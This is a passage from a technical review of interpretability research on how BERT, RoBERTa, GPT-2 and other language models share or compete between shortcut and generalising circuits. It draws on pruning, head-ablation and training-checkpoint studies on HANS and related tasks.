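*Failure by Interference* (Rai, Moran and colleagues, 2025) reports competition of this kind in trained language models. The study tested seven models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters, including CodeLlama-7b and four sizes of GPT-2. The models had to close the parentheses in a line of code. For example, "print(str(str(123" needs three closing parentheses, which the models write as a single token. Four sub-tasks, with 150 test examples each, required one, two, three or four closing parentheses. Every model was perfect when one or two were needed, but most did poorly with three or four, and GPT-2 XL scored 0% on both.

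Rai and colleagues measured each component's contribution by converting its output directly into scores for the four possible closing tokens. They called a component sound if it favoured the correct token at least 70% of the time on more than one sub-task. Such components were rare. Of CodeLlama's 1,024 heads, 27 reached 70% on one sub-task, six on two and only one on all four. That head was almost always right, while the full model averaged 96%.

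They then multiplied the outputs of the highest-ranked heads by a factor between 1.1 and 2 and left everything else unchanged. Boosting ten heads raised GPT-2 XL from 0% to about 100% on the sub-tasks it had failed. Boosting up to 60 heads brought every model to about 100% on all sub-tasks, except GPT-2 Small on the four-parenthesis sub-task. The models already contained the components needed to answer correctly, but other components had outweighed them.

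The faulty components may be simpler than the word "mechanism" implies. The correct token is always the same within each sub-task, so a head that always favours three parentheses scores 100% on the three-parenthesis sub-task without tracking the code. The sound heads must be doing more than this, because accuracy on one and two parentheses stayed almost perfect when Rai and colleagues boosted the same heads on every sub-task. A constant push towards longer tokens would have lowered that accuracy.

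The experiment also measures only what components add directly to the final scores. A sound head and a faulty head could read the same earlier components and still favour different answers. Boosting those earlier components can even be harmful. In GPT-2 Medium, boosting five heads that do intermediate work along with the original ten cut accuracy from about 100% to 4%. The strongest evidence for separate parts comes from Pythia-6.9b, where boosting either of two non-overlapping sets of four heads was enough to reach about 100%. But both sets favour the right answer, so this shows that the model has redundant good solutions, not that a good solution is separate from a bad one.

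Gains were smaller on arithmetic. Pythia's accuracy on multiplication rose from 14% to 35%, while GPT-2 XL stayed at 0% on addition. Interference seems to explain less of the failure on arithmetic. The parentheses data were synthetic, which Rai and colleagues say may exaggerate the benefit.

### Competing solutions that share parts

Recent tests in small models find that competing solutions often overlap. The clearest case for separation is an image experiment in *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026), where a classifier could recognise digits by shape or by a misleading colour. After training, the researchers froze the network and refitted its last layer for each feature, with a penalty that favoured using few neurons. Three of the 32 neurons in the last hidden layer carried shape, and a different one carried colour. But the penalty encourages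 this division, and both features passed through the same earlier layers.

Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, trained two-layer transformers to predict sequences from a fixed set of random processes. A model could memorise the processes or estimate the pattern from the current sequence. They traced a distinct circuit for each strategy and attributed one of the boundaries between the strategies to a race between circuits during training. Yet in the mature form of both strategies, the first attention layer looks up the previous item, and the difference lies in what the second layer does.

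*Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, 2025) describes two competing strategies that share a layer. A two-layer transformer first learned to label a handwritten character by copying the label of a matching example in its input, and later switched to labels remembered from training. Singh and colleagues gave earlier versions of the model the second layer from the end of training. Versions from after the initial phase behaved almost as before, so the strategies shared the second layer and the switch had happened in the first. The strategies competed for control of the output, but copying emerged quickly only because the other strategy was already developing the shared layer.

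In *Reason to Rote*, Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) directly tested whether memorisation and general rules use separate mechanisms. They trained small transformers on four-digit addition and on questions that combine two facts, and gave 5% of the training examples wrong answers. The models learned the general rule first and memorised the wrong answers later. If memorisation used a separate route, the correct answer should have been undetectable inside the model on the mislabelled examples. On addition, however, the second layer's output still pointed to the correct first digit about half the time, before later layers replaced it with the memorised one.

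The circuits for the two behaviours also overlapped heavily, and the general circuit appeared to be contained in the memorising one. When Du and colleagues erased the intermediate fact for the two-fact questions, such as the name of Adam's mentor in a question about the mentor's crush, recall of the memorised answers got substantially worse. A model that had simply stored the final answers would not need the intermediate fact. The order of learning is the reverse of BERT's, but the later behaviour again builds on the earlier one.

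Evidence from larger language models is less direct. Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2025) found in *Memorization Sinks* that memorised passages of natural-sounding text become entangled with general language ability, which makes the passages hard to remove afterwards. They separated the two only by training models with a dedicated set of neurons for each repeated passage.

In *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, Li, Fan and Zhou (2025) looked for delayed generalisation in OLMoE, a 7-billion-parameter model that sends each token through a few selected MLP blocks, called experts, in every layer. Benchmark performance improved well after the loss on related training data had levelled off, at different times for different groups of data. During that delay, the paths that different training examples took through the experts became more alike. If a single compact subnetwork had been taking over from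 a larger one, the change should have been more abrupt and uniform. But different examples can use the same experts even when two rival solutions do not, and Li and colleagues did not isolate such solutions.

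## The attention heads common to subnetworks that do and do not generalise

Bhaskar and colleagues fine-tuned one BERT model for each task and then pruned each model many times. They trained the MNLI model for five epochs, and it reached 83.3% in-domain accuracy. On HANS, it correctly classified 86.7% of the examples with subject-object swaps and 73.5% of those with misleading prepositional phrases, but only about 33% of those with a clause embedded under "if" or a verb. Even before pruning, the model gave the answer the shortcut predicts on most of the embedded-clause examples.

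They pruned this model with 12 random seeds at 50% sparsity and 12 at 70%. For the QQP model, which scored 91.2% in-domain, they used 30% and 60% sparsity. This produced 24 subnetworks for each task, all sharing that task's underlying weights.

### What the subnetworks lose

The twelve 50% sparse MNLI subnetworks were all nearly as accurate in-domain as the full model. They differed most on clauses under "if", where accuracy ranged from 4.1% to 50.2%. HANS has 1,000 examples of each type, so the sampling error is less than two points and can't explain this range.

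A subnetwork that did well on one type of example could do badly on another, as two of the twelve illustrate:

| | Subject-object swap | Clause under "if" |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | 86.7% | 33.0% |
| Subnetwork 5 | 19.5% | 50.2% |
| Subnetwork 8 | 41.4% | 18.0% |

Each of these subnetworks beats the other on one type. A general bias towards answering "non-entailment" would raise scores on both types, so the subnetworks probably kept heads that matter for different constructions. Subnetwork 2 was even more selective, doing well on clauses under "if" but not on clauses under a verb, although the same shortcut fails on both.

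Bhaskar and colleagues conclude that pruning different parts of the model seems to sacrifice generalisation to varying degrees. This fits the subject-object swaps, where subnetwork 8 had less than half the full model's accuracy. But subnetwork 5 scored 17 points higher than the full model on clauses under "if", which a loss of generalisation can't explain. Some of the parts missing from subnetwork 5 seem to have pushed the full model towards the wrong answer on these sentences. This resembles the interference Rai and colleagues found in models that close parentheses, and a shared core alone would not explain it.

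At 70% sparsity, the subnetworks still reached 74–76% in-domain accuracy, but almost none generalised to any of the four types. These subnetworks scored slightly higher than the full model on the HANS examples where the shortcut gives the right answer, as expected if they followed the shortcut more consistently.

In a separate experiment with three seeds at each sparsity, out-of-domain accuracy fell fairly steadily between these levels as sparsity rose. No subnetwork sparser than 30% generalised as well overall as the full model. The steady fall suggests that many heads each contribute a little to generalisation. If one small group of heads were responsible, accuracy should drop sharply once pruning broke that group. However, averaging over seeds could hide such a drop if it came at a different sparsity in each run.

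The 70% subnetworks were also 7 to 9 points less accurate than the full model in-domain, so they do not meet the 3-point standard of faithfulness that Bhaskar and colleagues use elsewhere. This complicates any comparison between the two sparsities, because a head that appears only at 50% might help correct the shortcut or might support ordinary in-domain performance, which is worse in the sparser subnetworks. Comparing the twelve 50% subnetworks with each other avoids most of this problem, since their in-domain accuracy is nearly equal.

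### Nine heads in all 24 subnetworks

Bhaskar and colleagues counted how many of the 12 runs at each sparsity kept each of the 144 heads. Nine heads survived all 24 runs on the MNLI model, five in layers 2 to 4 and four in layers 8 to 10, counting from zero. Eight heads survived all 24 runs on the QQP model, and five of these also survived all the MNLI runs.

On MNLI, the subnetworks that follow the shortcut share nine attention heads with those that partly generalise, so their solutions are not fully disjoint. The search could have found disjoint sets, because a 50% sparse subnetwork has roughly 66 heads and a 70% sparse one has roughly 35, which together are well under the model's 144.

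The same nine heads appear in every run, which would almost never happen if all heads were equally likely to survive. An overlap of nine between a single pair would be unremarkable, because two random sets of those sizes would share about 16 heads.

The QQP result is weaker evidence against disjointness because the sparsities were lower. The subnetworks kept about 97 and 50 heads, which add up to more than the model's 144, so some overlap was unavoidable. The recurrence of the same eight heads is still informative, since uniform random pruning would leave fewer than 0.001 common heads on average.

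Heads that survived often at one sparsity also tended to survive often at the other. The rank correlation was 0.74 for QQP and 0.82 for MNLI.

The MNLI subnetworks all share nine heads and, because no run removed an MLP layer, all 12 MLP layers. These 21 components make up about 45% of the components in a 70% sparse subnetwork. The MLP layers hold about two-thirds of the weights in BERT's 12 layers, so a subnetwork that is 70% sparse by component still has about three-quarters of those weights.

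The way the search measures sparsity may explain why it kept the MLP layers. An MLP layer counts as one component, as a head does, but has about 24 times as many weights. Removing a head brings the search as close to its target as removing an MLP layer, and probably does less damage.

In *When BERT Plays the Lottery, All Tickets Are Winning*, Prasanna, Rogers and Rumshisky (2020) pruned fine-tuned BERT models for as long as the models retained 90% of their performance. When they pruned heads and MLP layers together, 49% of the heads and 75% of the MLP layers remained. However, their procedure removed one MLP layer with each 10% of the heads, rather than using a search to choose between heads and MLP layers.

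When Prasanna and colleagues pruned only heads, just 22% of the heads remained. They infer that the model relies more on its heads when it has fewer MLP layers. The number of common heads may therefore depend on keeping the MLP layers, and a search that had to remove some of those layers might find more than nine common heads.

The shared MLP layers are weak evidence that two solutions are related. In the language model Llama-3.2-3B, Li and Subramani found that the circuits for six tasks shared 17 components, 14 of them MLP layers. They suggest that these layers do work that every task needs, such as storing knowledge and mapping tokens into a useful form.

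### Are the sparse subnetworks nested inside the larger ones?

In an appendix, Bhaskar and colleagues write that "the heuristic subnetworks are subsets of generalizing subnetworks". This means that the generalising subnetworks keep every head that a 70% sparse subnetwork keeps, which is a much stronger claim than that they share some heads. Their evidence is the correlation between survival frequencies, which doesn't establish the stronger claim.

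The nine common heads make up about 26% of the 35 heads in a 70% sparse subnetwork, or 21% of 43 heads if the sparsity figure covers heads alone. The other heads vary from run to run. The failure of the 70% sparse subnetworks to generalise is only indirect evidence that the common heads do not generalise on their own, because each subnetwork also contains about 26 other heads.

A direct test would measure containment, the share of the smaller subnetwork's heads that also appear in the larger one. In *Circuit Compositions*, Mondorf, Wold and Plank (2024) call this measure "intersection over minimum" and report it alongside the Jaccard index when comparing circuits for ten string-editing operations. For BERT, it would give one value for each of the 144 pairings of a 70% subnetwork with a 50% subnetwork. Values near 1 would support the claim in the appendix.

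The average over all 144 pairs requires no new pruning runs. If pᵢ is the share of 70% runs that kept head i, qᵢ is the share of 50% runs that kept it, and all subnetworks at a given sparsity have the same number of heads, then

- average containment = Σ pᵢqᵢ / Σ pᵢ

where both sums run over the 144 heads. If nine heads always survived and the rest survived at random, this would be about 0.57. The strong correlation suggests that the real value is higher, but it could still be well below 1.

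Suppose that nine heads survive every run, 30 others survive half of the runs at 70% sparsity and 80% of those at 50% sparsity, and the remaining 105 survive about 10% and 31%, respectively. The heads have the same ranking at both sparsities, so the rank correlation is perfect. But average containment is only 0.70, and a typical 70% subnetwork has about ten heads that a given 50% subnetwork lacks.

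The individual pairs would be more informative than the average. If the subnetworks share a core, a rule-following subnetwork should fit about equally well inside the 50% subnetwork that scored 4.1% on clauses under "if" and the one that scored 50.2%. If the subnetworks contain separate, competing solutions, it should fit noticeably better inside the one that scored 4.1%.

Even high containment could be a product of the search. The target sparsity rises gradually, so a run that ends at 70% passes through 50% on the way. Heads can reopen after closing, but most of the final heads were probably open when the run reached 50%. Comparing runs with different seeds would reduce this problem, though it would not remove it if most searches discard heads in a similar order.

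Containment also can't show whether the shared heads have the same function in both subnetworks. *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?* (2026) measures functional overlap separately from structural overlap, because a circuit may support another task even if the two tasks' circuits share few edges. To measure functional overlap, it runs one task's circuit on a second task and divides the resulting faithfulness score by the score of the second task's own circuit.

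The choice of test examples matters here. Mondorf and colleagues compare a "copy" operation, which reproduces a string, with an "echo" operation, which also repeats the last symbol. A copying circuit can match most of echo's output without repeating that symbol, so they add a score that counts only the positions where the two correct outputs differ. The non-entailment examples in HANS serve the same purpose.

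A functional test of nesting in BERT could start with a 50% subnetwork that partly generalises and remove every head that a given 70% subnetwork lacks. If the 70% subnetwork is nested inside it, the remaining heads should still reach 74–76% in-domain and fail on HANS. The reverse test would add the extra heads to the 70% subnetwork and check whether it begins to generalise. Bhaskar and colleagues report ablations that remove common heads from the full model, which test whether generalisation depends on those heads but not whether the subnetworks are nested.

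It would also help to know how much of a generalising subnetwork is shared and how much is additional. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports such a breakdown for circuits found on an equal mixture of two tasks. It gives the share of each circuit's edges that are also in the circuit for only the first task, only the second, both or neither. The same breakdown by head would show whether subnetworks 5 and 8 add different heads to a common base.

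### One fine-tuned model per task

All the MNLI results above come from a single fine-tuned BERT, which generalises unusually well to subject-object swaps. It scored 86.7% on these examples, while none of the 100 BERT models that McCoy and colleagues fine-tuned scored above 66.2%. McCoy and colleagues used a version of BERT that, unlike this one, ignores capital letters, and they trained it for three epochs instead of five. But the new model scored 33% on clauses under "if", lower than the 41% that the 100 models averaged on clauses introduced by words such as "unless".

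McCoy and colleagues warn that conclusions from one fine-tuned model might not hold for others. Repeating the pruning with 12 seeds doesn't address this, because every run searches the same weights. Bhaskar and colleagues also found common heads in a RoBERTa and a GPT-2 model, but fine-tuned only one of each.

Prasanna and colleagues provide some evidence about what would happen with other models. They fine-tuned BERT five times on each of nine tasks, pruned every model and measured how consistently the same heads survived across runs. Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was between 0.15 and 0.32 on every task. Most heads had low importance scores, so the procedure could have removed many of them with about equal success.

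But some components survived all five runs. For most tasks, a subnetwork of just these components had about 10–26% of the model's weights, and performance fell by only about 10 points on average. Another BERT fine-tuned on MNLI would therefore probably have common heads too, but they might not be the same nine.

The full QQP model barely generalises. It scored 14.8% on the adversarial PAWS examples, so a subnetwork that lost all of this ability would score less than 15 points lower. The eight common heads therefore show overlap mostly among subnetworks that follow the shortcut, and are little evidence of whether generalising subnetworks share heads with them. The MNLI evidence is also limited to the four HANS types on which BERT does best, since the model hardly improved on most of the others.

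Both tasks also require comparing two sentences, which may make a shared core of heads more likely. The shortcut and the correct comparison each depend on finding words that occur in both sentences, but the correct comparison must then check how those words relate to each other. A head that matches repeated words would be useful for either. The two solutions might be much less likely to share heads in a task where the shortcut uses different information from the correct solution, such as a single word that happens to go with one label.

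## What the common heads do and how generalisation depends on them

Nine attention heads remain after every pruning run on the MNLI model. To find out what these heads do, Bhaskar and colleagues looked at which tokens each one attends to, then removed heads from the full model and measured how accuracy changed.

### Where the nine heads attend

Four of the nine heads attend mainly between words that occur in both the premise and the hypothesis. They match words regardless of position, so in "The doctor advised the president" and "The president advised the doctor" they link each "doctor" to the other. Other heads in the lower layers attend to the token just before or just after the current one. The heads in layers 8 to 10 are harder to describe, but they often attend to the separator token between the sentences.

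Bhaskar and colleagues suggest that the separator heads may collect information from the whole sentence. Alternatively, these heads might contribute very little, since heads that contribute little often attend to a special token. Li and Subramani found one of these "attention sinks" among the heads that unrelated tasks share in Llama-3.2-3B.

None of these patterns requires the model to work out who did what to whom, which is partly why the name is "heuristic core". But an attention pattern only shows what information a head collects, and the model could use that information for several purposes, so the pattern can be misleading. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 small transformers to classify strings of parentheses, using training data that fitted two rules: equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses, and proper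 nesting. In some models, certain heads picked out the positions where nesting breaks down, and these models usually applied the nesting rule to new strings. But removing these heads showed that some types suppressed the nesting rule rather than supporting it.

### Removing one head at a time

If the nine heads only drove the word-overlap shortcut, removing one should weaken the shortcut and raise accuracy on the HANS non-entailment examples. For most of the heads, the opposite happened. Bhaskar and colleagues replaced each head's output with its mean and got these accuracies (in percent, counting layers and heads from zero):

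| Removed head | MNLI | Subject-object swap | Prepositional phrase | Clause under "if" | Clause under a verb |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.3 | 86.7 | 73.5 | 33.0 | 33.4 |
| Average head outside the nine | 83.2 | 86.2 | 73.1 | 33.5 | 34.1 |
| Layer 2, head 3 | 83.2 | 79.3 | 72.3 | 28.8 | 28.9 |
| Layer 2, head 5 | 83.4 | 70.3 | 58.6 | 28.5 | 23.6 |
| Layer 3, head 7 | 83.5 | 68.6 | 60.2 | 28.2 | 23.0 |
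| Layer 3, head 11 | 83.5 | 81.8 | 70.1 | 31.0 | 32.9 |
| Layer 4, head 0 | 82.9 | 45.4 | 41.8 | 21.2 | 12.7 |
| Layer 8, head 2 | 83.7 | 84.5 | 69.5 | 31.6 | 27.5 |
| Layer 8, head 11 | 81.0 | 88.3 | 76.5 | 37.6 | 34.1 |
| Layer 9, head 9 | 83.4 | 87.7 | 74.2 | 36.1 | 32.4 |
| Layer 10, head 10 | 81.5 | 84.7 | 72.2 | 41.1 | 38.7 |

Removing head 0 in layer 4 cut accuracy on subject-object swaps from 86.7% to 45.4%, while in-domain accuracy fell by only 0.4 points. Removing a head outside the nine lowered swap accuracy by about half a point on average.

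The drop must occur because the head matters specifically for examples like those in HANS. General damage to the model would also have lowered in-domain accuracy, and so would a general push towards answering "entailment", since about two-thirds of MNLI pairs have a different label. Li and colleagues found a similar pattern in their parentheses models, where the effect of removing a head was only weakly correlated between familiar and unfamiliar data.

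However, the nine heads behave differently. Removing one of the five heads in layers 2 to 4 lowered accuracy on swaps by 17.6 points on average, without lowering in-domain accuracy. Removing one of the four in layers 8 to 10 lowered accuracy on swaps by only 0.4 points, about the same as removing a head outside the nine, but lowered in-domain accuracy by 0.9 points. Removing head 10 in layer 10 raised accuracy on clauses under "if" from 33.0% to 41.1%, as one would expect if that head contributed to the shortcut. The evidence that generalisation depends on the common heads therefore mostly concerns the five in layers 2 to 4.

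The QQP model shows the same split on a smaller scale. Removing head 0 in layer 4 lowered its accuracy on the adversarial PAWS pairs from 14.8% to 3.3%, and removing head 5 in layer 2 lowered it to 9.9%. Both are also common heads of the MNLI model, where they are among the three whose removal most reduces accuracy on swaps. By contrast, removing any one of the three QQP common heads in layers 9 to 11 raised PAWS accuracy by 1.4 to 2.3 points.

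The sizes of these drops are not a reliable ranking of the heads, because mean ablation removes a different amount of signal from each one. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, put every ablation on a single scale. For a part with activation a on one input and a′ on a matched input with the opposite answer, replacing the activation with v leaves a signal of

- λ = (2v − a − a′) / (a − a′)

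where 1 is the normal signal, 0 is no signal and −1 is the signal for the opposite answer. Suppose a part's activation is 5 on true statements and 1 on false ones, and its mean over the whole dataset is 2. Mean ablation then gives λ = −0.5 on true statements, which is halfway to the opposite signal, but leaves half of the normal signal on false ones. A head with a small drop in the table may simply have lost less of its signal.

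### How generalisation could build on word matching

Bhaskar and colleagues infer that the model generalises by adding heads that take the core's output and compute something more complex from it. The doctor and president sentences can illustrate how this might work, although nobody traced these steps in the experiments:

1. A head that attends to neighbouring tokens adds to the premise's "doctor" the information that "advised" comes next.
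2. A matching head links the hypothesis's "doctor" to the premise's "doctor" and copies that information across.
3. In the hypothesis, "doctor" comes after "advised". Its vector now contains two conflicting facts about which side of the verb the doctor is on.
4. A later head or MLP layer detects the conflict and pushes the answer towards "non-entailment".

The overlap shortcut needs only the part of step 2 that establishes that each word has a match. The general solution also needs the match itself, because without it step 4 has nothing to compare. On this account, the lower heads are necessary but not sufficient for generalising. This fits both main observations. The 70% sparse subnetworks contain all nine heads and still fail on HANS, and the full model fails on many more HANS examples when it loses one of the lower heads.

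The last step probably differs between constructions. McCoy and colleagues added HANS-like examples to BERT's training data but left out certain constructions. BERT then scored 98% on a withheld construction with a prepositional phrase and 0% on withheld passives, so learning some constructions did not teach it to handle all of them. This could explain why the 50% sparse subnetworks generalise to different types of example. They may share the matching heads but keep different additional ones.

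One result fits the name "heuristic core" less well. When Bhaskar and colleagues also removed three of the lower heads together (head 5 in layer 2, head 7 in layer 3 and head 0 in layer 4), accuracy on swaps fell to 3.6%, because the model answered "entailment" on the other 96.4%. If these three heads supplied the overlap signal behind the shortcut, removing them should have weakened it, but the model followed the shortcut almost every time.

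The model must have another way to reach "entailment". Other heads may also detect overlap, or the model may be able to tell roughly that two sentences contain the same words without aligning them one by one. In either case, these three heads seem to matter more for the general solution than for the shortcut. "Heuristic" would then describe how simple the heads are, but not what the model mainly uses them for.

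### Are the drops superadditive?

Bhaskar and colleagues describe the drops as superadditive, meaning that removing the three heads together does more damage than the three separate removals added up. They take this as a sign that heads outside the core rely on it. The sums can be checked from their accuracies:

| HANS example type | Sum of single drops (points) | Joint drop (points) | Sum of single drops (log-odds) | Joint drop (log-odds) |
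|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject-object swap | 75.8 | 83.1 | 4.2 | 5.2 |
| Prepositional phrase | 59.9 | 62.4 | 2.6 | 3.1 |
| Clause under "if" | 21.1 | 12.9 | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| Clause under a verb | 40.9 | 28.7 | 2.2 | 2.3 |

In percentage points, the joint drop is larger than the sum on the first two types and smaller on the other two. The excess for prepositional phrases is 2.5 points, or 25 of the 1,000 examples, which is too small to mean much. For clauses under a verb, the comparison is unfair because accuracy starts at 33.4% and cannot fall by 40.9 points.

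Log-odds, defined as log(p / (1 − p)) for an accuracy p, avoid this floor because they can fall without limit as p approaches zero. On this scale, the drops are roughly additive for clauses under a verb but still clearly less than additive for clauses under "if", so the claim of superadditivity holds for some constructions but not others.

Superadditivity is also weak evidence that other heads depend on these three. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, distinguish three ways in which several parts can feed a later one:

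- In an AND gate, the later part needs all of its inputs. Removing one does as much damage as removing them all, so the joint drop is smaller than the sum.
- In an OR gate, any one input is enough. Removing one does little, but removing them all does a lot, so the joint drop is larger than the sum.
- In an ADDER gate, each input contributes separately and the drops add up.

If the additional heads needed the output of all three core heads, the drops should be less than additive. A superadditive drop suggests instead that the three heads can partly replace each other. Chen and colleagues found that OR gates typically connect backup paths for the same function, while AND gates often join different functions that are all necessary.

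Backup heads can have a large effect, as in GPT-2 Small's circuit for working out which of two people receives an object. Three heads write the correct name to the output, but removing all three lowers the model's preference for that name only from 2.57 to 2.29, because eight backup heads take over. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that removing the three heads and their backups together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the individual removals. This superadditivity comes from redundancy among the removed heads and doesn't require other heads to read their output.

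BERT's in-domain results also point to redundancy. Removing the three core heads one at a time changed MNLI accuracy by +0.1, +0.2 and −0.4 points, a total of −0.1, while removing them together lowered it by 2.9 points. On clauses under "if", the heads seem to work more like an AND gate, because once head 0 in layer 4 was gone, removing the other two lowered accuracy by only another 1.1 points. With all three heads removed, the model kept about 60% of its correct answers on these sentences, so it probably handles many of them without these heads, for example by reacting to the word "if".

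The single-head drops are better evidence of dependence, though they may understate it. Ahmad and colleagues weakened the signal carrying a true-or-false judgement in four larger language models and found 68 units that responded reliably. Of these, 52 had been opposing the signal and opposed it less once it was weaker, which offset some of the damage. If BERT contains similar units, removing one head would make that head look less important than it is.

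### RoBERTa and GPT-2

Bhaskar and colleagues repeated the experiment on RoBERTa, a model with BERT's architecture but more extensive pretraining. It generalises much better, scoring 99.4% on swaps and 83.1% on clauses under "if". Its twelve 50%-sparse subnetworks share 11 heads. Removing the most important of these, head 11 in layer 6, lowered accuracy on swaps by 9.6 points and on prepositional phrases by 19.3. Removing a head outside the 11 lowered these accuracies by an average of 0.3 and 0.1 points.

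Removing single heads has smaller effects in RoBERTa than in BERT but follows the same pattern. No single removal lowered in-domain accuracy by more than 0.6 points, while seven of the 11 lowered accuracy on clauses under a verb by at least 10 points. One raised accuracy on those clauses by 6.3 points. RoBERTa may have more backups for each head, which would make single removals less damaging, but the published results don't include a joint removal that could test this.

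As in BERT, RoBERTa subnetworks that generalise share heads with ones that don't, but in RoBERTa the two groups come from different stages of training. Even the worst of the 50% sparse subnetworks scored 46.0% on swaps, so all twelve generalise to some extent. The same 11 heads also appear in the subnetworks that Bhaskar and colleagues extracted from RoBERTa before it began to generalise.

The results for GPT-2 are more mixed. The model generalises so poorly that Bhaskar and colleagues could use only one type of non-entailment example, clauses under "if", on which it scored 47.4%. Twelve heads appeared in every subnetwork at both 40% and 60% sparsity. Removing six of them lowered accuracy on these clauses, by 12.9 points for two of the heads, while removing the other six raised it, by 10.2 points for one head. In BERT, removal raised accuracy only for the common heads in the higher layers.

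Unlike BERT's, GPT-2's subnetworks also seem to generalise better as they become sparser. Their average accuracy on clauses under "if" rose from 26.9% at 40% sparsity to 33.9% at 60%. Over the same range, though, accuracy on two types of example where the shortcut gives the right answer fell by about 12 points each, so the sparser subnetworks may simply be predicting "non-entailment" more often. Bhaskar and colleagues similarly suggest that GPT-2 has learned some shortcuts for spotting contradictions as well as the usual ones for entailment.

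The rise may also be partly due to chance. The 60% sparse subnetworks ranged from 16.8% to 51.9%, and with only twelve subnetworks at each sparsity level, the difference between the averages is less than two standard errors. The GPT-2 results therefore support the claim that pruned subnetworks have heads in common, but are only weak evidence that generalisation depends on those heads.

### Deleting heuristic heads does not debias the model

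Deleting a shortcut's heads could make a model more reliable if nothing else used them. In BERT, the general solution also uses the lower common heads, so deleting them makes the model less reliable. Deleting head 10 in layer 10 helps with embedded clauses but lowers accuracy on MNLI, swaps and prepositional phrases by 1 to 2 points each.

Deleting the heads behind a shortcut can work when the shortcut uses information that the task doesn't need. Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025), in *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, trained GPT-2 to classify film reviews as positive or negative, after adding one actor's name to some positive reviews and another's to some negative ones. Accuracy fell by about 30 points when a test review contained the name associated with the wrong label. A few heads in the last layers attended to the names and pushed the answer towards the associated label. Removing these heads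 cut the drop to 6 points and changed accuracy on the original reviews by less than 1 point. An actor's name is little help in judging whether the reviewer liked the film, whereas matching words between two sentences helps in comparing their meanings.

Training a model to avoid a shortcut doesn't necessarily remove the underlying information either. Mendelson and Belinkov (2021), in *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible*, compared ordinary fine-tuned BERT models with debiased ones. One of the methods they tested uses a weak model that relies on shortcuts. It multiplies the main model's loss on each example by

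- (1 − p)^γ

where p is the probability that the weak model gives to the correct label. With γ = 2, an example that the weak model gets right with 90% confidence has a weight of 0.01, while one where it gives the correct label only 20% has a weight of 0.64. The main model therefore learns mostly from examples where shortcuts fail.

Mendelson and Belinkov then trained a linear classifier, called a probe, to tell from BERT's final vector whether every word of the hypothesis occurred in the premise. They scored how much the probe shortened the description of the correct answers compared with guessing, so a higher score means the information is easier to extract. Ordinary fine-tuned BERT scored 3.2 on MNLI, and debiased models scored between 3.6 and 4.9. The debiased models also got 53% to 75% of the non-entailment examples in HANS's word-overlap category right, compared with 39% for ordinary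 BERT. In the method described above, raising γ made overlap even easier to extract.

This is what one would expect if models generalise by using overlap information better rather than ignoring it. But a probe can only show that information is present, not that the model uses it. There are also exceptions on SNLI, another entailment dataset, where two debiased models generalised better than the ordinary one even though overlap was slightly harder to extract from them.

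Lyu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Feature-Level Debiased Natural Language Understanding*, went further and designed a training method to make such information less accessible. It lowered the compression score for overlap from 3.29 to 2.79, and they report that it beat earlier debiasing methods on out-of-domain tests. So a model can generalise better without making overlap easier to extract. This is consistent with the shared-core account because the probe reads only the final vector. A model could match words in layers 2 to 4, use the matches to work out structure and then discard them before the last layer. Even after the new training, the probe still identified overlap with 85% accuracy, so much of the information remained.

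### Testing which heads read the core

The ablations show that BERT's generalisation depends on the lower common heads. They don't show which components use the output of those heads, or whether those components are attention heads or MLP layers. The average effect for heads outside the nine doesn't identify them, because an average of half a point over 135 heads could hide a few with large effects. Those few might be the additional heads that compute word order or structure.

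There is some indirect evidence that heads of this kind exist. *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026) studies heads that connect a displaced word to its place in the sentence, as when "what" is the object of "read" in "What did the doctor read?". In its experiments, multiplying the output of such heads by 1.5 in Gemma 3 1B, a small Google model, raised HANS accuracy from 52.3% to 54.9%. The gain is small and both scores are close to chance, so this is only weak evidence that structural heads help with HANS.

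Path patching offers a more direct test. The version in *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) measures how much one head, the sender, influences the output through another, the receiver. For BERT, the original pair could be "The doctor advised the president" and "The president advised the doctor", and the altered pair could repeat the first sentence twice. The test would then have three steps:

1. Run the model on both pairs and save the output of every head.
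2. Run the original pair again with the sender's output from the altered pair, while holding all other heads at their original outputs. Save the input that the receiver gets.
3. Run the original pair once more, changing only the receiver's input to the saved one, and see whether the answer moves towards "entailment".

If head 0 in layer 4 were the sender and the answer changed for only a few receivers, those receivers would be good candidates for the additional heads. Holding the other heads fixed in step 2 is essential because otherwise the scores include indirect routes. *Localizing Circuits for Deductive Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a variant that lets them change, and cautions that its scores therefore do not establish direct communication between two heads.

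Researchers can also test a claim about a whole set of paths. *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (2023) tests whether the information that heads continuing a repeated phrase use to find the earlier occurrence comes only from a head that attends to the previous token. The steps suggested above for the doctor and president sentences also combine a neighbouring-token head with a matching head, so the same kind of test could show whether BERT connects them this way.

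## When the common heads and the additional heads appear in training

If the shared-core picture is right, the common heads should be in place before BERT starts to generalise and stay in use while other parts join them. To check this, Bhaskar and colleagues saved a copy of the MNLI model (a checkpoint) every 500 training steps and pruned checkpoints from different stages of training.

### Effective size rises as BERT generalises

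The researchers estimated each checkpoint's effective size, using the checkpoint's own accuracy as the target. The in-domain effective size stayed roughly flat throughout training. The out-of-domain size and the size on an equal mixture of in-domain and out-of-domain data both rose steeply as the model began to generalise. RoBERTa's out-of-domain size also rose as the model generalised.

Bhaskar and colleagues conclude that BERT adds components to the ones it learned first, rather than switching to a sparser solution. In contrast, the grokking networks that Merrill and colleagues studied shrank to six or eight active neurons.

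Subnetworks of the finished model at 50% sparsity roughly match its in-domain performance, so about 78 of BERT's 156 components are enough in-domain. No subnetwork sparser than 30% generalises as well as the full model, so matching it out-of-domain takes around 109 components or more.

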